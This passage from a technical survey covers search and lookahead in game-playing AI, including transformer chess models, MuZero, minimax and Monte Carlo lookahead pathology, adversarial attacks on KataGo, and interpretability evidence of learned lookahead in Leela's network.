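| Leela, 400 rounds of search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| 270M transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

A value network doesn't output moves, so the value-only players score the position after each legal move, which is a one-step lookahead. They beat the policy-only versions by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, although the value and policy outputs also had different training targets. Tree search added another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. Leela's value network without tree search came within 52 points of the AlphaZero version that used 400 rounds of search, which suggests that a better evaluator can replace a good deal of search. Ruoss and colleagues warn, however, that the engines also differ in their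 inputs and training.

The transformer was 412 points below the Stockfish setting it learned from, and its Lichess rating dropped to 2,299 against bots. The paper gives three possible reasons for the drop. Humans tend to resign lost positions, ratings may not be comparable between the two groups of players, and bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

Human players' tendency to resign matters because the network sometimes failed to finish a won game. The training data gave every forced mate a win probability of 100%, so the network had no reason to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans until the position was no longer won. To reduce this problem, the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish scored all five above 99%, so the Lichess ratings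 reflect a little outside search.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, while networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. They note that deeper transformers might unroll more steps of a search-like computation. But the same result would follow if good chess heuristics simply built on one another over several layers.

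*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a transformer designed for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it beats their networks at a similar size with less computation. One of the paper's examples is a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. The transformer found the only move that holds the draw and correctly scored the position as drawn. A search that stops after a fixed number of moves can't establish by itself that the position is drawn, because the attacker can keep maneuvering past the limit.

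### How much depth a better evaluator replaces

A worst-case bound quantifies the trade-off between search depth and evaluator accuracy. Suppose a player without an opponent collects a reward at each step and can predict the next state and reward exactly. A reward that arrives one step later counts for g times as much, where the discount g is below 1. Let V*(s) be the total discounted reward that perfect play earns from state s, and suppose the evaluator f satisfies |f(s) − V*(s)| ≤ e in every state.

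With one step of lookahead, the player scores each action as r + g·f(s′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The reward is exact, so the score is off by at most g·e. Taking the maximum over several actions can't increase this bound, and each further step of lookahead multiplies it by g. At depth h, the score of each action is therefore off by at most g^h·e.

In the worst case, the lookahead overrates the action it picks by this amount and underrates the best action by the same amount. One choice then costs at most 2g^h·e. The player faces such a choice at every step, and the discounted costs add up to

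2g^h·e · (1 + g + g² + …) = 2g^h·e / (1 − g).

With g = 0.9 and e = 1, the bound is 18 at depth 1, 11.8 at depth 5 and 7.0 at depth 10. If e is 0, as with Shannon's exact evaluator for Nim, the bound is zero at every depth, so one step of lookahead is enough.

Halving the evaluator's error halves the bound. When g = 0.9, the player would have to look about 6.6 steps further to get the same improvement from depth. With 30 actions per state, even six more steps of full lookahead multiply the number of final states by 30⁶, or 729 million, which is a strong reason to spend computation on training a better evaluator.

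The bound limits the worst-case loss and does not predict typical losses. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no player can earn more than 10 at this discount, so bounds of 18 and 11.8 guarantee nothing. The formula is also of little use for chess or Go, where g = 1 because the result counts fully no matter how late it comes. The error in each score then stays at e however far the player looks, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Searching deeper still tends to help when it leads to positions that are easier to evaluate, such as those after an exchange of pieces.

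### How much depth MuZero needs

The bound also assumes that the player can predict the next state exactly, as AlphaZero can because it has the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans without using the rules to predict the next state. MuZero encodes its observations as a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. One learned function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. Another predicts the policy and value from a hidden state. The tree search then works much as in AlphaZero, except that backup also adds up the discounted rewards predicted along the path.

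These hidden states are trained only to produce accurate rewards, values and policies, so they don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct a future board. A probe for complete future positions could therefore fail on MuZero even though MuZero searches. This is an example of the problem that *Searching for Search* described.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it kept improving as Schrittwieser and colleagues increased the time per search to 100 times that used in training. On Atari video games, the gains from longer search were small and leveled off at about 100 rounds. MuZero played these games well even with a single round, which amounts to following the policy, and the paper suggests that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". In Ms. Pacman, however, search still improved on the raw policy throughout training,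 so the policy had not learned all of those benefits.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the uses of search in MuZero. During training, search supplies targets for the policy and chooses the actions that generate experience. After training, it chooses the actions on which the agent is evaluated. The team trained versions with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including Go on a 9×9 board, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Minipacman (a small maze game) and Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum).

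In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained policy and 100 is the score of full MuZero. None of the three versions shown used search during testing.

| Task | Deep search for targets only | Deep search for training actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
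| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that computed its targets with one step of lookahead and acted from its policy had a median of 46.7. Most of the improvement over this version therefore came from search during training, except in Acrobot and Go. Without search at test time, the Go agent won 40% of its games against a strong amateur-level program, compared with 72% for full MuZero.

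Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 during training, or left it unlimited, and tested the resulting policies without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees improved scores in Go and Sokoban, where the correlations between depth and score were 0.96 and 0.59, but even there a depth of 2 gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, deeper trees lowered the score.

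The number of rounds per search mattered more than the search depth. Adding rounds during training helped strongly in every task, up to a point, but adding them at test time did little overall. Test-time rounds still helped little when an exact simulator replaced MuZero's learned model. Searches of 25 to 625 rounds then improved on the baseline by a median of only about 2 percentage points, so an inaccurate model of the environment was not the main limit.

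The team also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, to see whether search could make up for a policy and evaluator trained on too few mazes. Search with the exact simulator helped somewhat, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but performance leveled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new kind of maze. Even an exact simulator is therefore of limited use when the evaluator is poor.

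Hamrick and colleagues conclude that simple, shallow planning may be enough for learning in many tasks. They also suspect that popular test environments, even Sokoban, require less sophisticated reasoning than researchers assume, so the results don't show that shallow planning would be enough for harder problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MuZero as a system in which search improves the training targets and training improves later searches.

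## When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Chess and Go programs usually play better the more they search, but looking further ahead can lead to a worse move. A program may delay a loss until it falls beyond the depth limit and then score it as avoided, or evaluator errors may become more common as scores pass back up the tree. Researchers found both problems in programs with hand-written search. A network that looks a few steps ahead in its activations and then relies on a learned evaluator could have the same problems.

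### Pushing a loss past the depth limit

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, introduced the term *horizon effect* for errors caused by the interaction between a program's evaluator and its rule for ending the search. Usually, the program faces a loss it can't prevent. It inserts delaying moves until the loss falls outside the search, so the evaluator scores a position in which the loss hasn't happened yet.

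Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives an example with a search three half-moves deep (White, Black, White). A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then Black traps it by advancing a pawn from c5 to c4. White can also push a pawn to e5, attacking a black knight.

| Line | Result at the depth limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3, pawn to c4, any White move | White loses the bishop | The same |
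| Pawn to e5, Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight | Even trade | Black avoids this line |
| Pawn to e5, Black takes the pawn, bishop to b3 | White has lost one pawn | Pawn to c4, and White loses the bishop as well |

The program pushes the pawn because losing a pawn looks better than losing a bishop. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), the bishop is still in danger on the next move, so the program gives up a rook for a black bishop, which delays the loss again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and turn a clear advantage into a hopeless position.

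The program in this example already uses *quiescence search*, a partial remedy that continues the search past the depth limit until the position is quiet. In many programs, a position is quiet when no sequence of captures would change the balance of pieces. Quiescence search prevents the mid-exchange errors that Shannon described, but it does not include Black's threat here, a pawn move to c4, because that move captures nothing.

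Greenblatt's 1967 chess program extended each new best line by two half-moves. That is enough to find the pawn move, but not a threat that takes two or more moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the depth limit would not solve the problem, and instead applied the same rules for choosing moves in both parts of the search. Another option was to record each threat the search found and check for it again before scoring a position. A better evaluator would also help, because if it scored a trapped bishop as already lost, the program would gain nothing by delaying the capture.

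Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain too early because a larger gain lies beyond its search limit. In one endgame, White can advance a pawn that is close to becoming a queen, and Black has to give up a knight to stop it. If White made two bishop moves first, Black would not have this defense and the pawn would get through, but a search of three half-moves finds only the immediate gain.

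### How small errors become common ones

In *lookahead pathology*, wrong decisions become more frequent as the search gets deeper. This differs from the horizon effect, a mistake at a particular depth that a deeper search often corrects. Beal and Nau independently discovered the pathology around 1980 while analyzing minimax, a procedure for choosing moves on the assumption that each side picks its best one.

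Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, use simple arithmetic to explain why looking further ahead can make decisions worse. Suppose an evaluator labels every position as a win or a loss for the player, and each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. When the opponent chooses between two positions, the lookahead predicts a win for the player only if the evaluator labels both as wins.

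| True values of the two positions | True result | Misreading | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | Win | Reads a loss if either label is wrong | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| A win and a loss | Loss | Reads a win if only the loss has a wrong label | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Two losses | Loss | Reads a win if both labels are wrong | 0.1² = 1% |

Scoring the position before the opponent moves would give an error of 10% in every row. Looking one step further therefore reduces the error when the opponent has a winning move and increases it otherwise. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game contains positions where looking further increases the error, because without them one side could lose only by its own mistake.

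The errors compound if the game has the right structure. Suppose there are two moves in every position. A player who is winning has exactly one move that keeps the win, and a player who is losing has none. Let w be the probability that the search misreads the position after the good move as a loss, and l the probability that it misreads the position after the bad move as a win. One more step of search changes them to

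w′ = 1 − (1 − l)² and l′ = w(1 − l).

If both moves get the same label, the player has to guess, so the probability of choosing correctly is 1 − (w + l)/2.

| Depth | w | l | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 17.3% | 82.8% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 14.2% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 66.9% |
| 8 | 61.4% | 21.6% | 58.5% |

In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that in a large family of game trees, as the search goes deeper without reaching the end of the game, the probability of a correct decision approaches that of a random choice. This happens because all the options increasingly receive the same score.

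Zuckerman and colleagues also designed a search that estimates its error at each position and keeps the direct score when searching further would be less reliable. In an artificial game with strong pathology, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at depth 7. However, the error estimates assume that mistakes are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that an evaluator that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it.

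### Why chess programs mostly escape

The increase from 10% to 19% assumes that the evaluator's errors on the two winning positions are independent. If it always mislabeled both together, the error would stay at 10%. Chess is closer to this case than to full independence, because a single move changes little on the board and a strong position usually leads to other strong positions.

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) tested this explanation with a board-splitting game that Judea Pearl had devised. Each square on the board starts with a random 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. Whoever makes the last move wins if the remaining square holds a 1. The evaluator counts the 1s on the board.

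In Pearl's version, the squares are independent. Nau's second version gives each branch of the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square holds a 1 if the values on the path to it sum to more than zero. The paths to two sibling positions differ only in their last branch, so the positions tend to be similar in strength. The table covers decisions 14 moves before the end, where one option wins and the other loses.

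| Search depth | Correct, independent squares | Correct, related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

Both columns use the same rules and evaluator, so the difference comes from how the values are arranged. The evaluator becomes much more accurate near the end of Pearl's game, so pathology can occur even when deeper positions are easier to judge.

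In 1983, Pearl proposed another explanation, that real games contain early endings, such as a checkmate in the middle of a chess game, and a deeper search finds more of these positions, whose value is certain. Abramson (1985) tested this in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* by giving the evaluator for Pearl's game a few patterns that guarantee a win, such as a full row of 1s. The pathology disappeared in every setting where counting 1s alone had produced it. Correlated siblings are therefore not necessary to remove pathology, though they are sufficient.

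Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, compared the proposed causes and settled on three factors:

- **Branching factor**, the number of moves per position. More moves make pathology more likely.
- **Local similarity**, the degree to which nearby positions have similar true values. More similarity makes it less likely.
- **Granularity**, the number of different scores the evaluator can give. More scores make it less likely.

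*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains how branching and granularity interact. Alternating maxima and minima removes the highest and lowest scores, and with b moves per position, each level keeps only one score in b. If the evaluator has few distinct scores, only two soon remain, and the search then behaves like the win-or-loss example.

The problem sometimes occurs in real games too. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 study found pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames it examined, although deeper search helped overall. The figure was 19.7% for the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. Kalah, an African board game in which players capture seeds, was pathological throughout when the number of moves was large enough.

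Searching deeper can also make evaluations less accurate without making decisions worse. Sadikov and colleagues, whose work Zuckerman and colleagues review, found this in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. The backed-up scores became less accurate with depth, but the error was similar for all the positions being compared, so the positions stayed in the same order and the choice of moves improved.

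A network that combines learned heuristics with a short lookahead may therefore have enough layers to look further ahead. If its evaluator makes many errors that are unrelated to one another, a longer lookahead could lower the network's score in training, so training would not favor it.

### Why the worst-case bound allows this

Pathology is compatible with the bound from the previous section, under which deeper lookahead reduces the loss that a flawed evaluator can cause, because the bound limits the size of the largest possible error and not how often errors occur. Taking the minimum of two scores can raise the probability of an error from 10% to 19%, even though it can't make the largest error any larger.

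With a discount of 0.9 and an evaluator that is off by at most 1, a player can lose at most 1.8 in value from one choice at depth 1 and about 0.7 at depth 10. If two actions differ in value by 1, the player might pick the worse one at depth 1 but can't at depth 10. If they differ by 0.5, the bound allows a mistake at either depth. A player could therefore choose correctly between them at depth 1 and wrongly at depth 10 in most situations without exceeding the bound.

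In an undiscounted game with only wins and losses, the bound guarantees nothing. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a single wrong label is an error of 2, the full difference between winning and losing.

### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's search averages scores where minimax would take the best or worst of them, so the minimax results do not carry over directly. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, examined the most common form of Monte Carlo tree search, called UCT. It scores a move by its mean value so far plus an exploration bonus,

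c · √(log n / m),

where n is the number of visits to the current position and m the number of visits to the position after the move. Unlike AlphaZero's bonus, this one includes no learned policy.

The paper introduces *critical win-loss games*, a family of artificial games of adjustable difficulty. Every position is a win for one side under perfect play. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves them losing. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. A winning player can therefore play any move at γ = 0 without losing the win, but has only one winning move at γ = 1.

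To see whether chess resembles these games, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions 10 and 36 half-moves into games and used deep Stockfish searches in place of the unknown true values. For each position, they measured the share of alternatives to the best move that changed the winner. This share was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of positions. Later in the game, it was either below 0.1 or above 0.9 in most positions, so chess seems to contain both stretches where few alternatives to the best move change the winner and stretches where nearly all of them do.

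Their theorem covers games with γ = 1. A UCT search of N positions is pathological, even with a perfect evaluator, if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N)).

This requires c to be about 330 for a search of 100 positions and about 233,000 for one of 10,000, whereas the standard formula corresponds to c = √2 for scores between 0 and 1. With such a large c, the bonus outweighs any difference in value, and the search spreads its visits evenly over the whole tree.

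Averaging makes good and bad moves harder to tell apart as it includes more deep positions. In a game with two moves per position and γ = 1, compare a position that is winning for the player to move with one that is losing. Two steps later, 75% of the positions below the first are wins for that player, compared with 50% below the second. After six steps, the shares are 67.2% and 65.6%, and both approach two thirds as depth increases. Minimax with the same perfect evaluator would choose correctly at any depth, so this failure comes entirely from averaging.

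The theorem alone would matter little in practice, but the experiments found pathology at much lower values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 rounds. They drew the evaluator's scores from the distributions of Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. At γ = 1, longer searches made worse decisions with every value of c, branching factor and evaluator they tried. At γ = 0.9, the effect appeared mainly when the branching factor and c were both large, and at γ = 0.5 it almost vanished. Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more.

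The problem occurred even though these evaluators could give many different scores, while the 2010 study might suggest that such fine granularity would prevent it. But each score was drawn independently once the game had fixed the winner, whereas Stockfish tends to give similar scores to similar positions. The high critical rates in chess therefore don't show that chess engines suffer from pathology. Tree search made both AlphaZero and Leela much stronger in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave the question of real games to later work.

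### KataGo's circular groups

Shared errors protect a search from pathology, but they are also hard for it to correct. For example, KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a network with tree search much as AlphaZero does, misjudges connected groups of stones that form a ring. A player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, and KataGo can fail to protect a ring until it is too late.

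*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that exploits this error. It won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo when KataGo used one round of search per move, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 rounds. More search helped KataGo only slightly, but it did help, so this is not lookahead pathology.

A plausible explanation is that the search uses the same network to evaluate the end of every line. If the network overrates the ring in nearly all of those positions, the scores used to compare moves share the same error. The search can correct it only by reaching positions close enough to the capture for the network to score them correctly.

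KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. Against a network from May 2023, the original attacker won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo used one round of search per move, and none of 400 when it searched more. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it learned to beat the updated networks, including in a game where KataGo used 100,000 rounds per move. In the new attack, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

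*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo's developer added positions from two newer attackers to its training in February 2024. The researchers again adapted an older attacker, which now builds a larger, more oblong ring. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but it still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 rounds per move. The shapes inside the rings differ between attacks, and humans can easily play correctly against all of them.

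## Lookahead inside networks that play chess and Go

Leela's policy network solved most of the puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison without tree search, but that does not show whether it looks ahead within a forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this by running a Leela network without its search program and looking for future moves in its activations.

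The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer, and information can move between any two squares. The network scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one where the piece stands (the source) and the one where it lands (the target). The team guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares they involve, which gave them specific activations to examine.

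### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Heuristics are enough for many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions where they probably are not. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the 1st and 3rd moves and the opponent makes the 2nd. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

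- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line.
- The large network gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious and there is one particular 3rd move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The selection favored sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set.

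Activation patching also requires a second, "corrupted" board for each puzzle. An unrelated position would change activations all over the network and reveal little about lookahead. The team therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each board by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a change only if it reduced the large network's probability for the right move to below 10% while barely lowering the small network's. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, because these often create a new and stronger move. From the rest, they picked the change with the least effect on the small network's move probabilities.

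### One sacrifice, layer by layer

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, because White's queen keeps the king from escaping to g8. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The corrupted version differs on h6, between h4 and the black king, where a piece would block the rook's check.

The team patched activations from the corrupted board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, the largest effect is at g6, where the network reads out its score for the knight move. In between, around layer 10, h4 becomes important, which is where the rook will land two moves later.

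Jenner and colleagues found the same progression across the full set of puzzles. They measured the log odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives it. Patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they took whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the corrupted square and the 1st move's target. Patching these squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

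Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no similar effect in puzzles where that square differed from the 1st move's target. The team was unsure why, though the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, and hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the player's 1st move look any worse. Patching the source squares of the player's moves also had much less effect than patching the target squares.

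### Attention heads that link present and future moves

In a transformer, attention heads carry information between tokens. For each ordered pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information passes from the first to the second, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, the 12th head in layer 12, called L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In the example, this is from h4 to g6, where the network needs the information to score the knight move.

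The team then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. It is striking that a single weight can matter this much, since the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in each forward pass. But the result depends on puzzles with sacrifices, where the 2nd move captures the piece that made the 1st. In puzzles where the two moves land on different squares, setting the other 4,095 weights to zero did more damage than setting this one to zero.

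Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do from its future square. The team identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, and named them *piece-movement heads*. The network's input already marks which squares some piece could reach from each square in one move, so the network does not have to learn this geometry from scratch. The team found few clear queen heads, possibly because the network combines rook and bishop heads for queens.

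To test whether these heads contribute to lookahead, the team took the heads for the piece that makes the 3rd move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to squares other than d4, such as the black king's. The connection between h4 and d4 stayed open, so the network could still represent the rook move but not its consequences. The team used puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where something remains to be worked out after the 3rd move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

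### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

L12H12 also suggested a design for a probe. If the head can find the 3rd move's target by comparing squares with the 1st move's target, a trained probe might do so more reliably. Given the 1st move's target t, the probe assigns each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t),

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32. It predicts the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts which piece will move there.

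The first probe used the activations after layer 12 to find the 3rd move's target with 92% accuracy on puzzles it was not trained on. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe is not just solving the puzzle itself. But in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview by Daniel Filan for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Jenner said the probe alone would not have justified claims about the mechanism. Subtracting the direction the probe had found often damaged Leela's play, but so did random changes to the activations. The team also had no results where they used the probe to make the network choose a different move.

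The three findings apply only to puzzles that Leela solves, because the team didn't know which future move to look for in the others. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the same signs of the correct line in puzzles where Leela ends up playing a different move.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. Cruz first sorted the puzzles by the squares where the pieces land, numbering each new square in order. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4.

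| Pattern | Where the three moves land | Effect of patching the 3rd move's target | Effect of patching L12H12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player continues elsewhere | Largest | Large (0.73) |
| 123 | Three different squares | Intermediate | Weak |
| 122 | The player lands where the opponent has just moved | Smallest | Weak |

No single head had a strong effect in the 122 and 123 puzzles. The averages that Jenner and colleagues report therefore come mostly from the kind of position where the effects are strongest.

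The ordering in the table also held for the player's next move, the 5th. Patching its target had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the last three moves follow the 112 pattern, and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where they follow the 122 pattern. Cruz infers that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. If each distance had its own memorized rules, the same ordering would have no reason to recur. Some groups of puzzles did not follow this ordering. In 12334 puzzles, for example, L12H12 mostly carried information from the 3rd move, whereas the ordering predicts the 5th.

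The limit of the lookahead appears to be around the 7th move, which is the player's fourth. Patching that move's target square had a small effect in most groups, and in the group where Cruz tested a probe for the 7th move, the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz could also decode the opponent's moves with probes, even though patching their target squares had shown no strong direct effect. The 4th move in the sequence, which is the opponent's, was harder to decode than the 5th, which is the player's.

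L12H12 also passes information back differently from a tree search. In 11223 puzzles, the head carries information from the 5th move's target directly to the 1st move's, as well as to the 3rd's. It does both in one layer, so it cannot first collect a result at the 3rd move and then pass it on to the 1st, as a tree search would. This fits the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that chess networks would not apply one clean procedure repeatedly.

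The network also seems to use separate mechanisms for different kinds of position. Head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while head L12H17 in the same layer matters more when it does not.

Search requires comparing several lines, but a network can look ahead along only one. For example, it could examine a single promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails. To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz needed puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and had a clear continuation after either. The two lines also had to use different squares, and the best line could not end in mate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

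Patching the 3rd move's target in one line often raised the probability of the 1st move in the other. When L12H12 was active in both lines, it carried information back along each separately. The network therefore represents the continuations of two candidate moves, and both affect its choice. This is the best evidence of search in Leela, but it is limited. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one candidate tends to strengthen the other, even if the network never compares them. The puzzle groups with published plots were also small, with only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

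Jenner described a similar test in the interview with Filan. His team set up a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack. Disrupting one attack left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both lowered it sharply, as one would expect if the network needed only one of them to work. The team never turned this into a full experiment.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how BT4, a newer Leela network, processes several candidate moves. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced which features affected the probability of a given move. The features behind different candidate moves formed largely separate, parallel paths. Over the layers, the important information for each move gathered on its source and target squares.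 BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel, which suits an output that scores each move from those two squares.

These parallel evaluations can miss even a checkmate in one move, which a program that tried every legal move would find. In one position, White had a queen move that gave immediate checkmate, but BT4 gave it only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture with check. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that put too much weight on defense around White's g2 pawn.

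### Patterns that span several moves

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another possible explanation for the evidence from Jenner and colleagues. The network may have learned *multi-move patterns*, complicated patterns that include conditions on where pieces can go later. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would have to include the fact that a rook can reach h4. The activations at h4 would then be important, the network would need a connection from h4 to g6, and a probe could find the rook move.

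The two explanations differ in how well the network should cope with unfamiliar positions. A general algorithm works on unusual inputs, whereas a network that relies on patterns has to see many versions of each pattern in training. The test in p.b.'s post therefore used chess problems by human composers, who design them to be surprising and hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, 1,895 had standard rules, a solution that Stockfish confirmed, and only one winning move.

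Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of the problems. If it had chosen those moves because it had found the win, its value output should also have predicted a win. But its average estimate of White's chance of winning was only about 40% in the mating problems it solved, however long the mate was, and about 30% in those it failed. Leela also solved long mates more often than short ones, although longer mates are harder for people and search programs. When White was far enough behind in material, the estimate fell to zero even in problems where Leela chose the winning move.

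Based on these results, p.b. ruled out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength. But p.b. accepts that the results also fit the hybrid picture, in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and lookahead occasionally helps.

Jenner replied in the comments that these problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because it looked natural. The original study had used a weaker network to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that it would select for puzzles that networks like Leela are bad at. Jenner found it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from lookahead, but did not think such unusual problems could rule out a larger role.

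In the final version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and measured the effect on the value output instead of the policy. The results were similar, and disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49. In their puzzles, then, Leela's estimate of its winning chances depends on the same head that carries information back from future moves. This counts against the idea that the network generally picks such moves without its value estimate reflecting that they win, though it doesn't explain the low estimates in composed problems.

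By the end of the exchange, the two could not name an experiment on which they would clearly disagree. One suggestion was to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general lookahead algorithm should adapt to these quickly, while knowledge of ordinary attacks should help little. But Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning would not show that Leela has a general lookahead algorithm. Jenner also expected that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns rather than clean algorithms.

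In the interview, Jenner said the team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for the broader claim that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. The team did not know whether the network starts from an attractive checkmate and works out how to prepare for it, or considers several first moves and evaluates what could follow each. The effects were large where they occurred, but some puzzles showed none. Jenner guessed that some lookahead is always running but often makes no difference because heuristics have already determined the move.

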